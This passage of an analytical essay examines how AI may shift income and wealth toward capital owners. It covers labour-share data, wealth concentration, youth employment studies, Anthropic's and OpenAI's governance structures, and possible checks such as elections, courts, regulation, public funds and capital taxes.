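The AI boom can also lower the labour share without AI replacing anyone. Corporate profits reached a record 13.2% of domestic income in the third quarter, up from an average of 9% in the year before the pandemic. Technology companies, which don't need many workers, now earn about 30% of the profits of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, up from less than 20%. Google's parent company, for example, earned about six times as much as Walmart last year with fewer than a tenth as many employees. But much of technology companies' profit comes from building data centres, and it could shrink when construction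 slows.

Loukas Karabarbounis, an economist at the University of Minnesota, thinks AI could be lowering the labour share more directly, even if it hasn't reduced employment. AI can do some of the work of highly paid people, so a computer science graduate might still find a job, but at a lower salary.

Inflation probably explains more of the most recent drop. The labour share equals

hourly pay / (output per hour × price of output)

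so it falls when pay grows more slowly than productivity and prices combined. By the bureau's first estimates for the second quarter of 2026, hourly pay was rising at an annual rate of 2.7%, productivity at 1.4% and the price of businesses' output at 7.0%. At those rates the labour share falls by about 5.3% a year, or about 1.4% in one quarter, which is what the bureau's figures showed: a drop from 53.7% to 52.9%. Most of that drop came from prices outrunning pay. The bureau has since raised its estimate of pay growth to 4.0% and of productivity growth to 2.1%, so the true drop was probably a little smaller.

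Such a drop can reverse when pay catches up. In Turkey, where inflation was extremely high in 2022, workers' share fell from 32.9% in 2020 to 26.1% in 2022, then rose to 36.9% by 2024, according to *Ücretin GSYH'deki payı Türkiye'de %34,5, dünyada %53* (Kıvanç, 2026).

If machines were already replacing workers on a large scale, output per hour should be growing unusually fast. American productivity has grown by 2.2% a year since the end of 2019, which is faster than the 1.5% of the previous business cycle but only equal to the average since 1947. Workers' hourly pay rose 1.0% more than consumer prices in the year to the third quarter, though only about half as fast as productivity.

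### Who owns the wealth

The richest 1% of American households held 32.5% of household wealth in the second quarter of 2026, the largest share since the Federal Reserve's series began in 1989 (Beren, 2026, *The Top 1% Now Hold 32.5% of U.S. Household Wealth*). The next 9% held 36.4%, and the bottom half held 2.3%.

Even among the rich, the richest are pulling ahead. The top 0.1%, about 137,000 households, own around $28 trillion, or 15% of total wealth, according to Mint's *The gap between the rich and the very, very rich*. In *The new K-shaped economy splits the rich from the ultra-rich*, Osmonbekov (2026) found in the same Federal Reserve data that their wealth has more than doubled since 2019, while that of the rest of the top 1% grew 68%.

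Most of these people didn't get rich from AI. Many own ordinary businesses such as car dealerships, and only 10% live mainly on wages. But of the $14.5 trillion they have gained since 2019, about $10 trillion came from shares and mutual funds, and AI has driven much of the recent rise in share prices. The bottom half's wealth grew by a larger percentage because of rising house prices and pandemic aid, but still averages only about $63,000 per household.

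The top 1%'s share hasn't risen steadily. Bloomberg Government's *Rich Americans Had a Good 2025, While Everyone Else Fell Behind* (2026) says it levelled off in the late 2010s and early 2020s, until three years of strong stock prices raised it again. Falling prices could lower it, and the Federal Reserve's figures stop in June, before the autumn sell-off. On November 5 the Nasdaq index, which includes many technology companies, was about 12% below its October record, according to The Next Web's "AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months..." (November 2026).

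A stock market crash would reduce wealth inequality only slightly. Stocks made up a record 33% of household wealth at the end of 2025, according to Axios' *Stocks drive record share of American wealth* (2026), and Beren reports that the top 1% own about 51% of stocks and mutual funds. If stocks lost a fifth of their value, the top 1% would lose roughly $6 trillion, but their share of total wealth would fall only from 32.5% to about 31%, which was its level in mid-2025 according to the Federal Reserve's *Share of Net Worth Held by the Top 1%* (2026).

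Elon Musk has the largest AI-related fortune, although much of it comes from cars and rockets. Mother Jones (2026) puts it at $830 billion, using Forbes data from March 9, 2026. That is about a fifth of what the bottom half of American households own together. The magazine also charts the fortunes of Larry Page, Sergey Brin, Jeff Bezos, Mark Zuckerberg, Larry Ellison and Jensen Huang. All of them were billionaires before ChatGPT, so at the very top AI has mostly enriched people who were already extremely rich. These figures predate the sell-off and Anthropic's stock market listing, which created new fortunes.

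### Young workers in exposed jobs

*AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets* (Fruits and Stout, 2026) reviews the research on AI and jobs for the International Center for Law & Economics, a think tank generally sceptical of regulation. Most studies compare jobs by "exposure", meaning how many of their tasks AI could help with. Workers in exposed jobs won't necessarily be replaced.

The most worrying study is by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen (2025), who used data from the payroll company ADP. After ChatGPT's release, employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations highly exposed to AI fell by about 16% relative to trend, while employment of senior workers remained stable. Bouke Klein Teeselink (2025) found that exposed British firms cut back mainly on junior staff and advertised lower salaries for exposed jobs.

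Other researchers found little or no effect:

- Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard (2025) linked a survey on ChatGPT use to official Danish records for 11 exposed occupations. The effect on earnings and hours was essentially zero through 2024.
- The Budget Lab at Yale found no clear relationship between exposure and unemployment in the United States through August 2025.
- Jonathan Hartley and colleagues (2026) found that 35.9% of American workers were using generative AI by December 2025. Wages had risen slightly as a result, and neither employment nor job openings had fallen significantly in exposed occupations.

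Andrew Johnston and Christos Makridis (2025) found that wages and employment grew in sectors more exposed to AI, especially for younger and more educated workers, though there was a decline in jobs that AI could do directly.

Most of these results can be true at the same time. If young people in highly exposed jobs were 2% of all workers, a 16% fall in their employment would lower total employment by only 0.3%, which is hard to detect in national data. The cause of the fall is less certain, because technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic and cut back when interest rates rose, which would also have hurt young programmers. The bigger limitation is that the data end in 2024 or 2025, when AI agents were far less capable, so even the most reassuring studies provide little evidence about the next few years.

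### Is there a useless class yet?

Harari's useless class isn't visible in the American labour market. Unemployment was 4.2% in September 2026. Employers had 7.5 million job openings that month, and 3.4 million people quit their jobs, according to ANI's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). People rarely quit in such numbers if they think no one else will hire them.

Job growth has been very weak, though. Employers added 2 million jobs in 2024, 584,000 in 2025, and only 29,000 in September 2026. AI might be one reason, but immigration policy is another. The National Foundation for American Policy, a research group, estimates that the number of foreign-born workers has fallen by 1.1 to 1.4 million since January 2025. A shortage of workers would explain why unemployment has stayed low despite weak hiring, while mass replacement by AI would not.

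Layoffs were low in September, at 1.6 million, but that figure would not include any graduates who never get a first job because companies use AI instead of hiring them. Two analysts at Goldman Sachs think AI could displace 6–7% of jobs while companies adopt it, although it would also create new ones. That would be a serious disruption, but most people would still have work.

### An unequal starting point

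In *AI in an Age of Oligarchy*, the economist Paul Krugman (2026) worries more about the inequality that preceded AI than about what AI has already done to inequality. He thinks AI's destructive effects would probably have been limited in the America of the 1950s or 1960s, when taxes were strongly progressive and the government enforced competition law vigorously. He expects greater harm today, when a handful of billionaires have enormous political influence, unless AI itself provokes a backlash.

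No statistic can confirm this thought experiment, but it fits the economic argument that the people who start out richest gain most from automation. It also suggests that the record wealth shares matter even if AI did not contribute to them, because the people who hold that wealth would own the machines.

However, the Federal Reserve's household survey found that incomes rose broadly between 2022 and 2025, even after inflation, and that income inequality fell slightly (Rugaber, 2026, *Americans 75 and older are wealthiest age group, Fed survey finds*). This doesn't contradict the fall in the labour share, because when a company keeps its profits, its shares may become more valuable, but its owners don't receive any income until they get a dividend or sell.

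Global income inequality has also fallen a lot, mainly because of growth in Asia. The economist Branko Milanovic wrote in *Foreign Affairs* in 2023 that the global Gini coefficient had dropped from about 0.70 to 0.60 in two decades. This happened while computers and the internet were spreading, which is evidence against the claim that modern technology always concentrates income. But the world is still almost as unequal as South Africa, and AI could slow the decline if poor countries lose the advantage of cheap labour.

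### Telling an AI-driven shift from a cyclical one

The American economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter, according to RTTNews' *U.S. GDP Surges Much More Than Previously Estimated In Q3* (2026), and profits often rise faster than wages in a boom. Several measurements over the next few years could show whether workers' share of income is likely to recover.

| Measurement | If the shift is mostly cyclical | If AI is causing it |
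| --- | --- | --- |
| Labour share after inflation and growth slow down | Recovers within a few years | Stays low or keeps falling |
| Productivity | Grows at about its usual 2% a year | Grows much faster than pay for years |
| Labour share after depreciation | Changes little | Falls too |
| Profits | Fall when data-centre building slows | Keep rising at companies that use AI to replace staff |
| Young people in exposed jobs | Find work again when hiring picks up | Stay shut out, and older workers start losing jobs too |
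| Other rich countries | Follow their own business cycles | See similar falls in the industries that use AI most |

A recession would make these measurements harder to interpret for a while. Companies often automate work when they are already cutting staff, so a job might disappear because of the recession and then stay gone because of AI.

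## Can voters, courts and laws limit the owners of AI?

If workers' share of income keeps falling, governments could still tax the owners of AI, regulate them or break up their companies. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, who shared a Nobel prize in 2024, think such choices matter more than the technology itself. In *Power and Progress* (2023), they argue that lords and clergy took most of the gains from medieval Europe's better mills and ploughs. In Britain's early industrial revolution, output per worker rose for decades before wages grew much. Ordinary people gained later, when new industries needed more workers and those workers could vote and organize.

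Tax Research UK, a tax policy blog, takes the same view of AI and calls its outcome "politically chosen". In Acemoglu and Johnson's history, however, workers could influence that choice largely because employers needed them. The two economists want companies to develop AI that makes workers more useful instead of replacing them, but Trammell and Patel think trying to keep human labour necessary forever would be hopeless. If they are right, the most useful precedents are reforms that didn't depend on workers' bargaining power.

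### Which limits on the railroad barons depended on workers

AI is often compared to the railroads, partly because of the scale of the spending and partly because railroad owners made decisions that normally belong to governments. Angelo (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei expresses deep discomfort*, recalls that on November 18, 1883, railroad companies replaced North America's many local times with four time zones, so clocks in many towns struck noon twice. Zuckerman's Prospect essay *AI's railroad to corruption* uses the comparison as a warning. In the best-known railroad scandal, Union Pacific insiders used a construction company to overcharge their own subsidized railroad, and sold shares in that company cheaply to members of Congress.

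Sitaraman (2026), in *The Oligarchy Problem in American Foreign Policy*, worries about a similar closeness today. At the G7 summit in June 2026, the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind sat on either side of President Trump.

Americans did eventually reduce the power of the railroad and oil barons, through several reforms.

| Reform | What it did | Who pushed for it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Railroad regulation, 1887 and 1906 | Banned unfair rates, then let officials cap them | Farmers and merchants who paid the rates |
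| Antitrust law, 1890 | Let courts break up monopolies | Small businesses, farmers and other voters |
| Income tax, 1913 | Took up to 7% of the highest incomes at first, and 94% by 1944 | Farmers and reformers, then wartime governments |
| Wider voting rights, 1913 and 1920 | Let voters choose senators directly, and women vote nationwide | Mass political movements |
| Union rights, 1935 | Made employers bargain with unions | Organized workers |

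Unions relied on workers' ability to strike. High income taxes also relied on ordinary people, though less obviously. Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage argue in *Taxing the Rich* (2016) that governments raised these taxes mainly when conscripting millions of soldiers, because it seemed unfair to make ordinary people risk their lives while the rich profited. A government with a robot army wouldn't need conscripts, so it wouldn't face that argument for taxing the rich.

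Railroad regulation and antitrust law are more encouraging precedents, because the farmers and merchants who wanted them could vote and were the companies' customers. But antitrust law did little to reduce owners' wealth. After the Supreme Court broke up Standard Oil in 1911, shares in the successor companies rose and John D. Rockefeller became even richer, even though he had lost control of the industry.

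### Who can overrule whom at Anthropic

Some checks on an AI company's leaders are inside the company. Anthropic adopted an unusually complicated set of these checks before its stock market listing in November 2026. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes five classes of shares.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Share of profits |
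| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | The public and the founders | At most 49.9% on general matters | Yes |
| F | One share, held by a company of the seven co-founders | 50.1% on general matters | No |
| T | One share, held by the Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects most of the board | No |
| N | Partners such as Amazon and Google, and Anthropic's own charitable fund | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
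| E | Employees other than the founders | Limited matters only | No |

The trust has five seats, one of them empty, and its trustees include Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that the trust can't dismiss Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, but it can replace most of the board's directors. Outsiders have little influence over the trustees, who choose their own successors. The agreement that governs the trustees isn't public, according to loops (2026) in *Anthropic's corporate structure*.

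The founders elect the remaining directors and decide most other shareholder votes. Issuing more stock can't dilute their 50.1%. By the figures in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, each founder also has about 1.6% of the total vote through ordinary shares, so they have about 61% if all seven agree.

Trustees and founders therefore seem to check each other, but not equally. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi reads the filing as letting the founders overrule the trust if the employees side with them. The trust is a real obstacle to a chief executive who has lost the staff's support, but a much weaker one to founders who have it.

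The founders' children could inherit their ordinary shares but not the controlling vote, which ends if the founders' company has fewer than three of the seven founders as members for 90 days. That makes a dynasty less likely, but the founders could keep control for decades, and Zvi thinks their vote will last well past the point when Anthropic expects AI to transform the world. The trust's power has no end date. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* adds that once the founders' vote ends, directors will serve staggered three-year terms, which will slow a hostile takeover.

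Founder control is common in technology. Of the 31 American technology companies that went public in 2025, 15 had more than one class of stock, which can give founders extra votes. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* contrasts Anthropic, where seven founders share control, with SpaceX, where Elon Musk holds it alone. Shared control is safer, since four of the seven can outvote the chief executive. But the seven may not vote independently, because they all left OpenAI together and two are brother and sister.

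None of these people answers to the public. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance profit against its mission of developing AI for humanity's long-term benefit. But under Delaware law, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce that duty.

### OpenAI's foundation

OpenAI's history shows how an internal check can fail. In November 2023 its nonprofit board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* recounts how Microsoft, other investors and OpenAI's staff got him reinstated within five days, and two of the three directors who had fired him resigned. The board had the legal power to dismiss him but couldn't run the company without investors' money and the company's researchers. If AI did most of the research, both boards and chief executives could more easily defy the staff.

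When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, its nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the business and the right to appoint and remove all of the business's directors. This gives the foundation more formal power than Anthropic's trust, which elects only a majority of Anthropic's directors and owns no economic stake. But nearly the same people sat on both OpenAI boards at the time, so the foundation's directors were mostly overseeing themselves.

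Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) rates Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation as more important than OpenAI's foundation, but OpenAI's business is now a public benefit corporation too. The attorneys general of California and Delaware won concessions before they accepted OpenAI's restructuring, including a requirement that its directors consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits, on questions of safety and security. The two states had this leverage because they oversee charities, so they don't have it over companies that never had a nonprofit parent.

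### Giving away money but keeping control

Amodei has warned repeatedly about people in his own position. In January 2026 he wrote that the thing to worry about is wealth concentration that "will break society" (quoted in Fore, 2026, *Anthropic’s billionaire cofounders are giving away 80% of their wealth*). He pointed out that Musk was already richer than Rockefeller had been, even though most of AI's economic effects were still to come. In February, according to Angelo, he said that power in the industry had concentrated "almost overnight, almost by accident", and that this made him at least somewhat uncomfortable.

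All seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic equity. At the offer price of $83, each held shares and options worth about $20 billion after the listing, so each would keep about $4 billion. The pledge may be hard to enforce. Fore notes that most signers of the Giving Pledge, an earlier promise by billionaires to donate most of their wealth, haven't yet followed through.

Even if the founders keep their promise, they won't lose control. Lichtenberg calculates that they could give away 98% of their shares and still have their say over the controlling vote. Amodei can also vote about 4.6 million shares that belong to donor-advised funds, which are charitable accounts whose donors recommend where the money goes. Yet in the January essay, quoted in cyanbane's *soup of numbers and operations*, he said those at the forefront of the AI boom should be willing to give away "both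 their wealth and their power". The founders' plan gives away their wealth but not their power. They argue that investors would otherwise push the company to put profit ahead of its mission. This is a serious argument, but the plan requires everyone else to trust seven people.

Amodei also supports progressive taxes, either general or aimed at AI companies, according to Kahn's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity* (2026). If many jobs disappear for good, he would consider a basic income or an investment account for everyone, according to InfoCom's *Η Anthropic θέλει κρατικό έλεγχο για AI μοντέλα υψηλού κινδύνου* (2026).

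Amodei's proposals for regulation have made critics more suspicious. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that expensive safety rules would crush newcomers and protect Anthropic. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, the rules Anthropic proposed in June would cover only developers that train very large models and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion on research. Small start-ups would be exempt, but a serious challenger might have to start complying just as it began to threaten the leaders.

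### What voters changed in November 2026

Democrats won both houses of Congress in the midterms. From January 2027 their committees can summon AI executives and demand documents without the president's agreement. To pass a law, they need his signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses.

By the end of 2025 Leading the Future, a political group backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had raised about $125 million. Transformer's "What the blue tsunami means for AI policy" (November 2026) judged that industry groups did poorly and groups favouring safety rules did well, although AI seemed to decide few races. The industry groups' heavy spending therefore didn't get them the results they wanted. But Anthropic, itself an AI company, had given $20 million to Public First Action, one of the groups favouring safety rules. If AI fortunes keep growing,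 voters may increasingly choose between campaigns that different AI owners have paid for.

Voters had a more direct effect on data centres. CNBC counted 41 local ballot measures in 10 states, and nearly all went against the industry, according to Political Wire's "Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure" (November 2026). Such votes can stop or restrict building in one county, but the developer can then try another. Still, voters don't need jobs to have this leverage, because a data centre needs land, water and electricity, and even a delay is expensive while computing is scarce.

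Amodei thinks people oppose data centres largely as an outlet for broader economic worries about AI. That may be true, but farmers who resented railroad freight rates had broader worries too, and still got useful laws. The bigger threat to local votes is that Trump and his allies want federal law to override state rules on AI. The Nation warns that this would undercut the revolt against data centres.

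### What auditors, judges and regulators can force

On September 29, 2026, Trump and the leading American AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for all AI. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, according to Reuters' "Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor" (December 2026). The commitments are voluntary, so the accord can't force the companies to keep them.

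An auditor with enough access might still find secret loyalties that could help someone seize power, or notice one company pulling far ahead. But auditors need to be independent. The American Conservative points out that a founder of one of METR's funders now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, and that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to evaluate it.

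State transparency laws are binding but weak. California's law requires developers of frontier models to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, about what Anthropic took in every six and a half minutes at its October rate of revenue.

Judges can do more. California sued OpenAI on November 16, alleging that inadequate safeguards made the attack on Hugging Face foreseeable, according to the Los Angeles Times' "California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards" (November 2026). Four days earlier, Public Citizen and other nonprofits had sued five leading developers to stop them from building more advanced models. If the plaintiffs win, the courts could order payments, new safeguards or, in the nonprofits' case, a halt. But a judge has to find that a company broke the law, and becoming too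 powerful isn't illegal. Antitrust law allows a monopoly if the company won its customers fairly.

European regulators have the broadest standing powers. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model, order the developer to withdraw it from the EU market and fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide revenue in the previous financial year. Anthropic's revenue in 2025 was $4.6 billion, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Zvi quotes, so a fine in 2026 could reach about $138 million. These rules cover matters like safety and copyright, not ownership. A separate law, the Digital Markets Act, lets the Commission make a large platform company sell part of its business in extreme cases.

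Amodei's latest proposal would let the government block unsafe models and might impose a wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model could help build its successor. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to go much further and ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. If such a ban worked, it would prevent full automation by these systems and therefore the most extreme kinds of ruling class.

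### Giving everyone a share

Governments could also give everyone a stake in AI companies. Sanders has proposed an AI sovereign wealth fund, a public investment fund that would own assets for the whole population.

Such a fund would have to be enormous to replace wages. If Americans collectively owned 10% of Anthropic, each person's share would be worth about $515 at the company's value after its first day of trading. To match the $300,000 per citizen in Norway's fund, the United States would need about $100 trillion, more than half of all American household wealth.

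Starting early makes the target much easier to reach. If automation raised returns to 30% a year, $515 would grow to about $98,000 in 20 years if none of it were spent. Public ownership also avoids the problem of collecting taxes from reluctant billionaires every year. But the government first has to get the shares, either by buying them at a high price or by taking them from owners who will resist.

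### Would a capital tax hurt workers?

Trammell and Patel prefer a progressive worldwide tax on capital. Albrecht objects that workers would pay for it as long as the economy still needed them. Savers want a certain return after tax and will invest less if they can't get it. Workers then have fewer machines to work with, and their wages fall.

Suppose machines lose 10% of their value every year and savers want another 5%, so a machine has to earn 15% to be worth buying. If the government takes half of the owners' profit, the machine has to earn 20%, because savers must now make 10% to keep 5%. With the production formula from the economic argument, an elasticity of 2, A = 1 and a = 1/3, the tax eventually has these effects:

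| | Without the tax | With the tax |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wages | 100 | 58 |
| Tax revenue | 0 | 18 |
| Owners' income after tax | 95 | 18 |

Even if workers got all the revenue, they would have only about three-quarters of what they had before. With an elasticity of 1, wages would fall only to 87, so Albrecht is right that the tax does more harm when machines can easily replace people. A worldwide tax wouldn't solve this, because savers could spend their money instead of moving it abroad.

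But the owners lose far more than the workers do. Their income is nearly as large as the workers' before the tax and less than a quarter as large after it. Someone who mainly wants workers to prosper should oppose this tax, but someone who mainly fears a ruling class might accept the workers' losses in order to keep the owners weak.

Albrecht's objection mostly no longer applies under full automation, because wages would be too small a share of income to matter much. Trammell and Patel admit that the tax would slow growth even more than it does now, since growth would come from accumulating capital. They still think it would be worthwhile, because governments would no longer need to reward hard work and voters tend to regard inherited income as less deserved than wages.

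The tax would help workers most after full automation, but by then they may have lost the power to impose it. Governments could pass the law earlier and delay the tax until labour's share of income fell below a certain level, but future politicians could repeal it.

Other taxes do less damage. A tax on land can't make owners move it or produce less of it, but natural resources earn too little of world income for a tax on them to contain inequality. A flat tax on consumption doesn't discourage saving, but Trammell and Patel accept that it wouldn't stop ownership from concentrating. They also want to tax large inheritances and subsidize small ones. About half of what people leave behind is money they didn't live long enough to spend, so such a tax should discourage saving less than other capital taxes. It also targets the passing of wealth between generations, which makes a ruling class last.

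### Too slow, too well connected and too easy to leave

The strongest reason to doubt all of these checks is that they are slow. In his June essay, Amodei compared the political system to Treebeard, the tree creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to greet another tree. The Supreme Court broke up Standard Oil 21 years after Congress passed the antitrust law. The government's search case against Google has lasted six years so far and began before ChatGPT existed. A company whose lead depends on accelerating research could gain or lose that lead before a court scheduled a trial.

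AI companies also have unusually good access to the people who would write the laws. Bloomberg reporters, quoted in The New Republic's *How the Tech World Turned Evil*, found that top White House officials call Andreessen Horowitz before any other outsider when they consider moves that could affect technology companies' AI plans. Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025), in *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, doubt that regulation alone can work, partly because AI companies have so much political influence. They want journalists, researchers and artists to bargain jointly over whether developers may train on their work, and ask governments to confirm that this wouldn't break antitrust law. Joint bargaining could help now, but like a strike, it works only while the companies need what people are withholding.

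Governments can evidently still refuse the most powerful people in the AI industry. In September the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI all supported slowing down AI development. Trump rejected the idea and Chinese state media attacked it, according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. In this case the refusal left AI less restricted, so influence over the government may matter as much as the government's strength.

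Capital can also move abroad. Suppose an investor has equal amounts in two countries and one of them raises its tax. The investor can leave existing factories in place and put all new investment in the other country. At a return of 5%, that country has twice as much of the investor's capital as the one that raised its tax after about eight years. At 30%, this takes about a year and a half. Robots that don't need local workers could also operate almost anywhere, perhaps even in international waters or space.

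Governments can punish today's tax havens because most are small. A haven full of self-replicating robot factories might outgrow the countries that wanted to punish it. For now, large countries can get around this problem by taxing owners according to where they live or, as the United States already does, their citizenship, since people are much less willing to move themselves than to move their money. This would work less well against owners rich enough to buy themselves a friendly country.

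### When the state becomes the owner

If a government takes control of AI from private owners, its officials may become a ruling class. Trammell and Patel mention that the state could own all capital and share the income equally. They think this might be more efficient, but it would put all the machines under one authority. Like an oil state, that government would not live on taxes on its citizens, because its income would come from the machines.

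Alaska shows the risk on a small scale. Since 1982 the state has paid its residents a yearly dividend from an investment fund built with oil revenue. In 2016 the governor cut the payment roughly in half to help close a budget gap, and the state's supreme court upheld the cut. Alaskans could at least vote the politicians out. Shares in people's own names would be harder to take away than a promised dividend, although a government that no longer feared its citizens could take the shares too.

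Trammell and Patel also suggest that people might keep some power after losing their economic value, because even a few could do enormous damage, for example with engineered viruses. They would like to find a safe way to give ordinary people enough of this destructive power to demand a say, but they don't explain how. Such power would be a dangerous basis for a constitution, since anyone able to threaten a government with it could also kill their neighbours.

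Courts offer a less frightening check on the state. In early 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. In August a federal judge ruled that the designation was unlawful retaliation, according to the court records listed in AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. If the state had owned Anthropic, nobody would have been in a position to refuse the military. But judges have no soldiers of their own, so the ruling works only if officials obey it.
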